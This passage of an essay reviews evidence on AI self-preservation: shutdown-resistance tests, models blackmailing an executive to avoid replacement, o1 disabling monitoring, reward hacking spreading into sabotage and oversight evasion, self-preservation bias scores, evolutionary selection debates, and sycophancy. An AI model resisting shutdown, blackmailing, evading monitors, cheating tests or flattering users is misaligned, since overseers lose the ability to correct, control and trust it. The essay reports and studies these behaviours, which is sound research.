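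Palisade later tested thirteen models with increasingly clear instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the results for the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction to comply, they resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

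Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought that the models had resisted shutdown because Palisade's instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. The DeepMind team stated which instruction took priority and explained how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. According to Thorstad, resistance then disappeared in all three models they tested. It did not return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

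BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication using Palisade's code. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's much larger sample. With DeepMind's clearer instructions, it resisted in none of 100 runs. That is too few runs to rule out a low rate of resistance, since a model that resisted 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of complying in all 100.

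BlueDot also notes that the models Palisade tested resisted more when the instruction to comply was in the *system prompt*, which holds a developer's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because developers usually train models to give the system prompt priority. The placement may explain why Chin reports a resistance rate of about 90% for Grok 4 even under a strengthened instruction.

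Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is fair for the runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown nearly every time without one, and people who give an agent a task will often not think to mention shutdown.

### Four explanations

Resistance in these tests could have several causes, which predict different things:

| Explanation | How it would arise | What it predicts |
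|---|---|---|
| Habit of finishing tasks | Reinforcement learning rewards completed tasks, so the model learns to get around obstacles | Resistance stops once the task is done |
| Ambiguous instructions | The model has to guess whether the task or the shutdown matters more | Resistance stops once the instructions settle this |
| Imitation of human text | Pretraining text is full of people, and fictional AIs, who fight to survive | Resistance depends on how much the situation resembles such a story |
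| Aim to survive | Training gave the model a lasting preference for its own existence | Resistance continues after the task is done and grows when shutdown is permanent |

The DeepMind team tested the first prediction by ordering the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is strong evidence against a powerful aim to survive, at least in those models.

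The first two explanations complement each other. Unclear instructions create the conflict, and a habit of finishing tasks leads the model to resolve it in favour of the task. According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is partly responsible, because it mainly rewards correct final answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether models resist shutdown more when it is permanent. Chin reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more when they were told they would never run again, but permanent replacement made no difference in DeepMind's test with clear instructions. A weak preference for survival that clear instructions override would produce both results. Imitation of stories would too, since permanent deletion resembles a character's death more than a restart does.

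Researchers also disagree about how reassuring the results with clearer instructions are. An agent that resists because shutdown would interrupt its task is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, even if it doesn't value its own existence. Some therefore argue that fixing one case with an instruction leaves the same reasoning in place for cases the developer didn't foresee. The DeepMind team answers that a goal the user supplied is much less dangerous than one the model brings to every task, because the user can also supply limits. The disagreement is about whether instructions will keep overriding such reasoning as models become more capable, which tests of current models can't settle.

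### Blackmail to prevent replacement

In Anthropic's agentic-misalignment study (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. As Chin describes it, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. An instruction not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not eliminate it.

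Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would pursue the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain by a habit of finishing tasks or a conflict between instructions, so it is better evidence that models aim to survive than anything in the shutdown tests. But the scenario, with its secret affair and deadline, resembles a thriller, and a model might produce blackmail only because that is how such a story would be expected to continue.

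Later training results are also consistent with imitation. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training on examples of AI safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs had cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Chin adds that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. However, Claude blackmailed much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning rather than as a test. A low score may therefore be partly due to the model recognising a well-known scenario.

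Chin argues that if blackmail is suppressed, the motive behind it will emerge in another form. He cites other misconduct that Anthropic later found in its tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. These findings show that fixing one behaviour doesn't fix the rest. But helping with fraud does nothing to keep a model running, so it is weak evidence that the behaviours share a motive of self-preservation.

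Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests when its instructions pressed it to pursue a goal, and in less than 1% without that pressure. This result fits task pursuit better than self-preservation.

### Survival in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether models try to survive when given no task. They put agents into a grid world where every action uses energy and an agent with none left dies. The prompt described the rules and the possible actions, which included killing another agent to take its energy, but set no goal. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food in the world. A second version added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation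 game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, "game" version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Some agents shared their energy instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt, even though sharing could shorten its life.

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, a change as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a real survival instinct, since death in a game is not real. But a drop would also be expected if GPT-4o were only imitating human writing, because people write differently about games than about starvation.

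In another test, the agents had to collect treasure from the north of the grid. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models headed for the treasure in every trial, and GPT-4o-mini did so in half. When the path crossed a poison zone and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, four models complied in only a third of trials. The comparison with the safe path shows that the danger changed their behaviour, but not that they valued survival above the task, because an agent that dies can't collect the treasure.

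Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Two other results support this explanation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while more restrictive prompts reduced it in most. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, which an aim to survive wouldn't by itself lead them to do. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up the human tendency to protect loved ones and strangers.

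### Comparing models before and after training

In an early questionnaire study by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023), models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts. This comparison isolates the effect of training, but it measures what a model writes about itself, not what it does when it can resist.

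Fine-tuning can instil self-preserving behaviour if the training examples contain it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on arguments that their continued operation was worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios. One model, repeatedly asked for a short incident note, kept recommending that the company leave it running during a migration. It argued its case openly, without refusing or deceiving anyone.

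Training can increase misconduct even when the examples don't mention survival. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on artificial records of agents using tools. In Anthropic's scenarios, the model then leaked confidential information about 24% of the time, up from 4.6%, even when the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. Blackmail, which would have protected the model, stayed below 3%, so the training increased leaking far more.

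In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a model that share the same base. They invented 1,000 cases in which a company could replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model decided every case twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which a model chose to keep the current system when it played that role but chose the replacement when it played the other. A model that chose at random would score 25%, but it would also make the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that reversal extremely rare.

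Thirteen of the 23 models tested scored above 40%. As a control, the models also judged the cases as outsiders. Their decisions in the replacement's role usually matched their decisions as outsiders, but the most biased models often decided differently in the current system's role. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resisting replacement. Even so, a model might argue for whichever side it has been assigned, as a lawyer does, without caring about its own survival.

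The ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 76.6%, while the "thinking" version, whose training included reinforcement learning for reasoning, scored 33.2%. If reinforcement learning always strengthened self-preservation, we would expect the opposite. But the thinking version also reasons before it answers, and that could account for the whole gap. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, turning off reasoning raised the score from 41.6% to 85.6% with the same weights. The thinking version's lower score may also come partly from recognising the test, because telling it that it was being evaluated lowered its score further, to 19.7%.

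### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can cause wider misconduct comes from an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025). They trained models on coding tasks where the models could cheat the tests, in conditions meant to resemble the training of commercial models. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged AI safety research, cooperated with malicious users and tried to evade oversight. Training rewarded only passing the tests, so the other misconduct is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues also saw after training models to write insecure code.

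The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which models were told that cheating was acceptable. They still cheated, but the other misconduct did not follow. The spread of misconduct therefore seems to depend on how the model interpreted cheating, and not just on which actions earned reward.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They tracked misconduct throughout training. It rose as cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. This design isolates the effect of training much better than testing finished models does.

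Two of the evaluations bear directly on self-preservation and power-seeking. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a colleague for misconduct so that its employer would expand the model's role. But these are only two of the ten components of the overall score, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more self-preservation.

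They also tried to prevent the spread by training models on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The models adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, while cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

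Some replications have found different results. Jose and Stastny cite one by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that learning to cheat led to little other misconduct. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that it could solve by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of unfamiliar tasks rose from 3% to 38%, but its rate of harmful actions in the agentic-misalignment test rose only slightly, and extreme misconduct stayed near zero. The studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

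Models taught good rules may not apply them when under threat. Khursheed and colleagues also trained three versions of the model to follow written rules, including a rule against causing harm. Before any training in cheating, two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in the agentic-misalignment test.

Reward may also explain why OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This looks more like fitness-seeking than an attempt to survive.

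### Do more capable models resist more?

If self-preservation comes with capability, more capable models should resist shutdown more often. Some results fit this prediction. Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and the models that resisted most in Palisade's tests were the most capable of the thirteen. In the poison test, however, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro headed for the treasure every time, while several smaller models usually held back.

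Migliarini and colleagues list each model's self-preservation rate and its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation between the two works out at about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 23 models. It gives no sign that more capable models are more prone to self-preservation, but it is not quite the covariance that predicts the side effects of selection, since the models also differ in how their developers trained them.

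Differences between companies are much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a fast version of Grok 4 have similar GPQA scores, 83.4% and 85.7%, but their self-preservation rates are 3.5% and 77.7%. Training choices probably explain much of this gap, and Anthropic's may have made Claude too willing to be replaced. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced, even by models that scored worse.

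## Is competition between AI developers natural selection or breeding?

Such large differences between companies suggest that developers can shape a model's behaviour much as breeders shape a dog's temperament. But a company that has to outsell its rivals may not be free to choose the traits it wants. The power-seeking claim becomes more plausible if competition makes AI development work like natural selection. If development still works like breeding, the result depends on which traits developers want and which they can detect.

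### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case for natural selection comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different purposes.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate whatever worked before.
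3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will largely determine which ones spread.
5. Selection of this kind tends to favour selfish traits, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and few people deny that AI development meets them. The dispute is about the last two.

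For the fourth step, Hendrycks describes how a company might gradually hand over control to an AI. After a year of getting successful advertisements from the AI by giving it detailed instructions, managers start simply asking it for a new campaign. Later they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each change saves money, and a company that refuses falls behind. Hendrycks thinks developers have already made a similar trade. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning because it performed better, although they understood those systems less well.

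For the fifth step, Hendrycks compares AI agents to animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon become rare. He expects something similar among AI agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will tend to earn more. An agent that has become difficult to switch off will likewise tend to outlast one that is easy to stop. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

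Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI often counts as selfish if it does a job so well that a person loses theirs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also applies the term to an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand. This definition is much broader than power-seeking, and would also cover pocket calculators, which spread at the expense of clerks who did sums by hand.

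### How Darwinian is AI development?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this reveals little about the traits AI systems will develop. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, in which a population's position shows how closely its evolution resembles a textbook case. The dimensions include how accurately members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next, and how much success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal cases. They multiply at different rates, but they copy themselves without mutation, so selection has no new variants to act on.

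Several dimensions separate AI development from typical evolution in animals:

| Dimension | Typical animal evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
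| Selection | Whatever affects survival and reproduction | People with aims and some foresight |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if engineers changed models at random, the result would depend on which changes people chose to keep. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from animals that nobody bred.

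Hendrycks defends his approach by noting that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether evolution occurs. But it does affect which traits evolve, as the differences between wolves and spaniels show. The criticism therefore succeeds against the inference from lions to AI agents. Even so, the people who select AI systems might favour selfish ones for reasons of their own, or without noticing.

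### What breeding can do

Biologists usually call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are fully domesticated, according to Boudry and Friederich, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many obedient and gentle breeds because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

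In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut began the best-known experiment on breeding for tameness, using 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. They tested how each pup reacted when a person offered it food and tried to touch it, then bred from the tamest, typically about one male in twenty and one female in five. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that tameness would reflect inheritance instead of experience. Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The share rose to 35% in the twentieth generation and 70% to 80% by 1999.

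In 2019, Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and their colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, so they were not wild at the start. Some of the physical changes that writers had credited to Belyaev's experiment, such as white patches on the coat, were already present in Canadian farm foxes. Trut and her colleagues rejected the comparison between the two populations.

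The dispute is mainly about whether selecting foxes for tameness also produces spotted coats and floppy ears as a correlated response. The change in behaviour is much less in doubt. But if earlier breeding had already favoured calmer foxes, the experiment is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could tame a wild population. The starting point matters for AI too. Developers begin with models that have learned both kindness and ruthlessness from human writing, so selection for cooperative behaviour can build on tendencies the models already have.

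Belyaev's institute also bred a line of foxes for aggression towards people, and it became more aggressive. Boudry and Friederich give the similar example of fighting dogs, and warn that a domesticated system need not be safe. An army that kept only its most lethal AI weapons would still be breeding them, but for lethality.

They also agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. They expect that after many generations such systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off, and they cannot rule out that an accident or a reckless person might start this process. But they doubt that it would stay undirected for long, because a sufficiently intelligent system could plan its own successors. Natural selection would then matter less, though this offers little reassurance if the system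 plans for its own ends.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from an open environment.

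The distinction between natural selection and breeding resembles that between feral and domesticated systems, but Müller and colleagues also worry about breeding. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for larger plants, and neither trait makes the organism harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. A news release from the authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that such selection will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*).

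These are separate predictions. Greater intelligence would clearly make an AI more *able* to deceive someone, but it would make the AI more *likely* to try only if intelligence were linked to a motive. That link, the covariance between capability and power-seeking, is uncertain.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, denies that the link exists. He notes that developers have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a good example of ability growing without ambition. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write code and use other computers could apply the same ability to its own situation, so even a small flaw in its aims might become harder to correct as it improved.

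Müller and colleagues also object that people who compare AI development to domestication assume somebody is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for obedience, while a social media platform selects for content that keeps people watching and criminals select for skill at hacking. Boudry replies that domestication normally involves many breeders, and that thousands of medieval farmers produced local crop varieties without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs, so a single selfish type is less likely to take over.

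Selection for different purposes can still favour some of the same traits. Breeders of sheepdogs and lapdogs want different animals, but both need animals healthy enough to reproduce. Similarly, if being hard to remove helped AI systems stay in use whatever their job, that trait could spread among systems that otherwise had little in common.

Boudry published a shorter version of his case in PNAS in July, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied in the same journal. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour (their *phenotype*). Such testing can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

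A simple calculation shows how easily. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. The chance that 10,000 independent tests reveal nothing is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

Suppose a model has a fault that causes a disaster about once in every 100,000 tasks. If the model scores slightly better than a rival without the fault, the developer will probably choose it. Customers who then give it a million tasks a day can expect about ten disasters a day.

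In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged by phenotype, and that they improved dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already acknowledged the dangers, citing potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They also quote Darwin that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ.

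Breeders have long got useful results without understanding what they breed, but that doesn't show that the risk is similar for AI. A breeder who overlooks a rare fault may get a few bad litters, while a developer who overlooks one may copy it to every customer at once. Foxes bred for tameness also didn't know that their reaction to an outstretched hand would determine whether they bred, whereas a model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test. Selecting models by their behaviour then favours passing tests as well as being safe.

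Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

Boudry and Friederich are right that deception cannot be the origin of the motive, but the motive could arise without a long series of small evolutionary steps. For example, reinforcement learning on faulty tests can produce misconduct within a single training run, and developers who remove only the misconduct they can see will leave the systems that hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument does not rule out such scenarios, but they don't discuss them because they are not Darwinian.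 Their conclusion is therefore about whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish, not how likely AI systems are to be selfish overall.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. During the Covid pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

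A ban would need a way to recognise systems that have come too close to evolving by themselves. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the system around a model as well as the model itself. That seems sensible, since the same weights could be under a company's full control in one place and part of a self-copying program in another.

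### Does a competing company still choose freely?

Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can produce results nobody intended, but argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

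Both industries had strict regulators, so these examples show that rules and liability can make competition compatible with safety, not that competition produces safety by itself. They also involve accidents that are hard to hide. Hendrycks's two agents, one that never breaks the law and one that tries not to get caught, show why this matters. Suppose that breaking the law earns a company an extra b dollars a month, that the authorities catch it with probability q each month, and that being caught costs L dollars. Looking only at money, breaking the law pays on average if

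b > qL

If b is $4,000, q is 1% and L is $300,000, the expected loss is $3,000 a month and the lawbreaking agent does better. If an inspector doubles the chance of detection, the expected loss rises to $6,000 and the law-abiding agent does better. So weaker constraints give an agent more options, as Hendrycks says, but they increase its fitness only if those options remain profitable after penalties and lost customers.

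AI could be a harder case than aviation. Boudry and Friederich give two reasons: general-purpose systems can fail in far more ways than a reactor can, and engineers understand much less about how they work. Both problems make q smaller. But they argue that wide use will also bring wide testing, with many different people selecting for safety. More testing of visible behaviour helps with faults that tests reveal but does little about faults that appear only outside tests.

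A company may also choose freely and still lose to one that chooses differently. Take two AI companies of equal size. One accepts restraints on its agents that reduce its growth from 50% a year to 40%. After ten years it will have about a third of their combined business:

1.4¹⁰ / (1.4¹⁰ + 1.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.33

Less restrained agents can become more common without any manager wanting them to. The foresight that Boudry and Friederich emphasise exists inside each company, but selection between companies may involve none. Darwin used the term *unconscious selection* for something similar in farming, where people changed a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they liked best. Competition between AI developers often fits that description better than it fits deliberate breeding or natural selection.

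This kind of selection is slow, however, compared with how quickly companies and governments can respond. In the example, the cautious company still has about 41% of the business after five years. By then it may have found a cheaper form of restraint, or a regulator may have imposed the same restraint on both companies. Lions, by contrast, cannot agree on a rule against killing cubs. Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle his argument depends on. We would need evidence about what customers and developers choose to know how strongly real markets push in either direction.

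### Can a useful system be selfish?

Many people who doubt that AI will become selfish point out that developers want it to be useful. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects systems that don't do what people want to die out quickly. Drexler similarly argues that machine learning selects for useful work rather than survival.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, contrasts the origins of values in organisms and language models. An organism has to keep producing and repairing its own parts or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given it internal preferences that stand in for selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model produces outputs for people, and its goals come from their prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own towards survival or dominance.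 He argues that it does absorb human values from its training text, and that the main task is therefore to make sure it applies ethical values intelligently.

This explains why we should not expect a language model to fear death as an animal does. But the mechanism Heylighen describes could still work in an AI that has no body to maintain. If developers keep models that users approve of, training may give those models internal preferences that stand in for approval, just as a dislike of bitterness stands in for avoiding poison. Such a preference usually leads to useful work, but it can also lead to flattery or to hiding a mistake. Human writing contains the desire to survive and to dominate as well as ethical values, so a model that absorbs values from it could absorb both.

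Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work out the best way to pursue a single fixed goal in the real world, because there are far too many possible consequences to compute. He takes this to rule out instrumental convergence. That conclusion seems too strong, because an agent doesn't need to compute every consequence to notice that a shutdown script will stop it from finishing its task. Some models in Palisade's tests avoided shutdown without any such calculation.

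Hendrycks lists usefulness first among the traits that could help AI systems spread. Next to it he puts merely *appearing* useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. Customers would treat these combinations differently:

| System | How long a customer is likely to keep it |
|---|---|
| Useful and easy to replace | Until something better appears |
| Useful and hard to replace | Even after something better appears |
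| Seems useful but isn't | Until the customer finds out |
| Openly takes resources for itself | Not long |

Selection for usefulness works well against the last kind of system and fairly well against the third. It doesn't work against the second, because the customer gets something of value. A useful system can therefore be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, and its usefulness may protect it.

Boudry and Friederich would reply that this stretches the word "selfish" too far. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people by making the dog cute adds nothing to the fact that people like cute dogs. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish only if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Much of the disagreement comes from these two definitions. Market selection could easily favour systems that are selfish in Hendrycks's sense while producing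 few or none that are selfish in the stricter sense.

The power-seeking claim depends on who makes the system hard to replace. Suppose an accounting agent keeps a firm's records in a format that no other program can read. If the company that sells the agent designed it that way, the agent is no more power-seeking than a printer that accepts only its manufacturer's ink. If the agent itself chose the format to make its replacement less likely, that would be self-preservation. Customers would see the same inconvenience in both cases, and by renewing the contract they would reward both equally.

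## What do developers and users select for in practice?

Customers who renew a contract may not know which of a system's traits they are rewarding. Evidence on what the market favours therefore comes mostly from experiments with simulated customers, and from developers' accounts of why they released, withdrew or kept particular models.

### Models trained to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, each with a different biography. Training worked as follows:

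1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Each audience member comments on both messages and chooses one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose. In one version, called *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Two equally persuasive models would each win 50% of the contests, so the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model exceeded 50%. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The results for text feedback were:

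| Task | Model | Gain | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models made more false claims in five of the six cases, despite instructions to be truthful. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

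Some of these changes are small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which is within the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, a much clearer increase. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points.

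The results don't show that the audience selected *for* falsehood, in Sober's sense. That would require evidence that false messages won more often than accurate ones about the same product, candidate or article. Qwen made more false sales claims while barely improving its win rate, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The audience may have favoured vivid, specific writing, with false details as a side effect. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

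### What simulated audiences can and cannot show

El and Zou checked one of their simulated results with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to people's first impressions of a sales pitch. El and Zou did not run this check for elections or social media.

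Nobody in the experiment received a watch case and found that it wasn't silicone. Real customers can return a product, write a bad review or buy from someone else next time. Suppose that a false claim raises a seller's chance of a sale from 50% to 56%, and that a share r of the buyers return the product because of it. The claim still increases sales if

0.56(1 − r) > 0.5

The seller therefore gains only if fewer than about 11% of buyers return the product, before counting any fines or damage to its reputation. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could notice and penalise invented information. A single choice between two messages does not measure this later pressure, which could be strong for a watch case but weak for a political claim that voters never check.

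The results also depend on how the researchers describe the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with facts such as age, education and income, the models still won more contests after training. Misleading sales claims rose by an average of 18% compared with the untrained models, and populist language by 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

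A simulated audience would be more realistic if AI assistants shopped for people. Sellers would then be using models to persuade other models, and whatever persuaded those models would spread, whether or not it would have convinced a person.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, real users' ratings contributed to a similar problem. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

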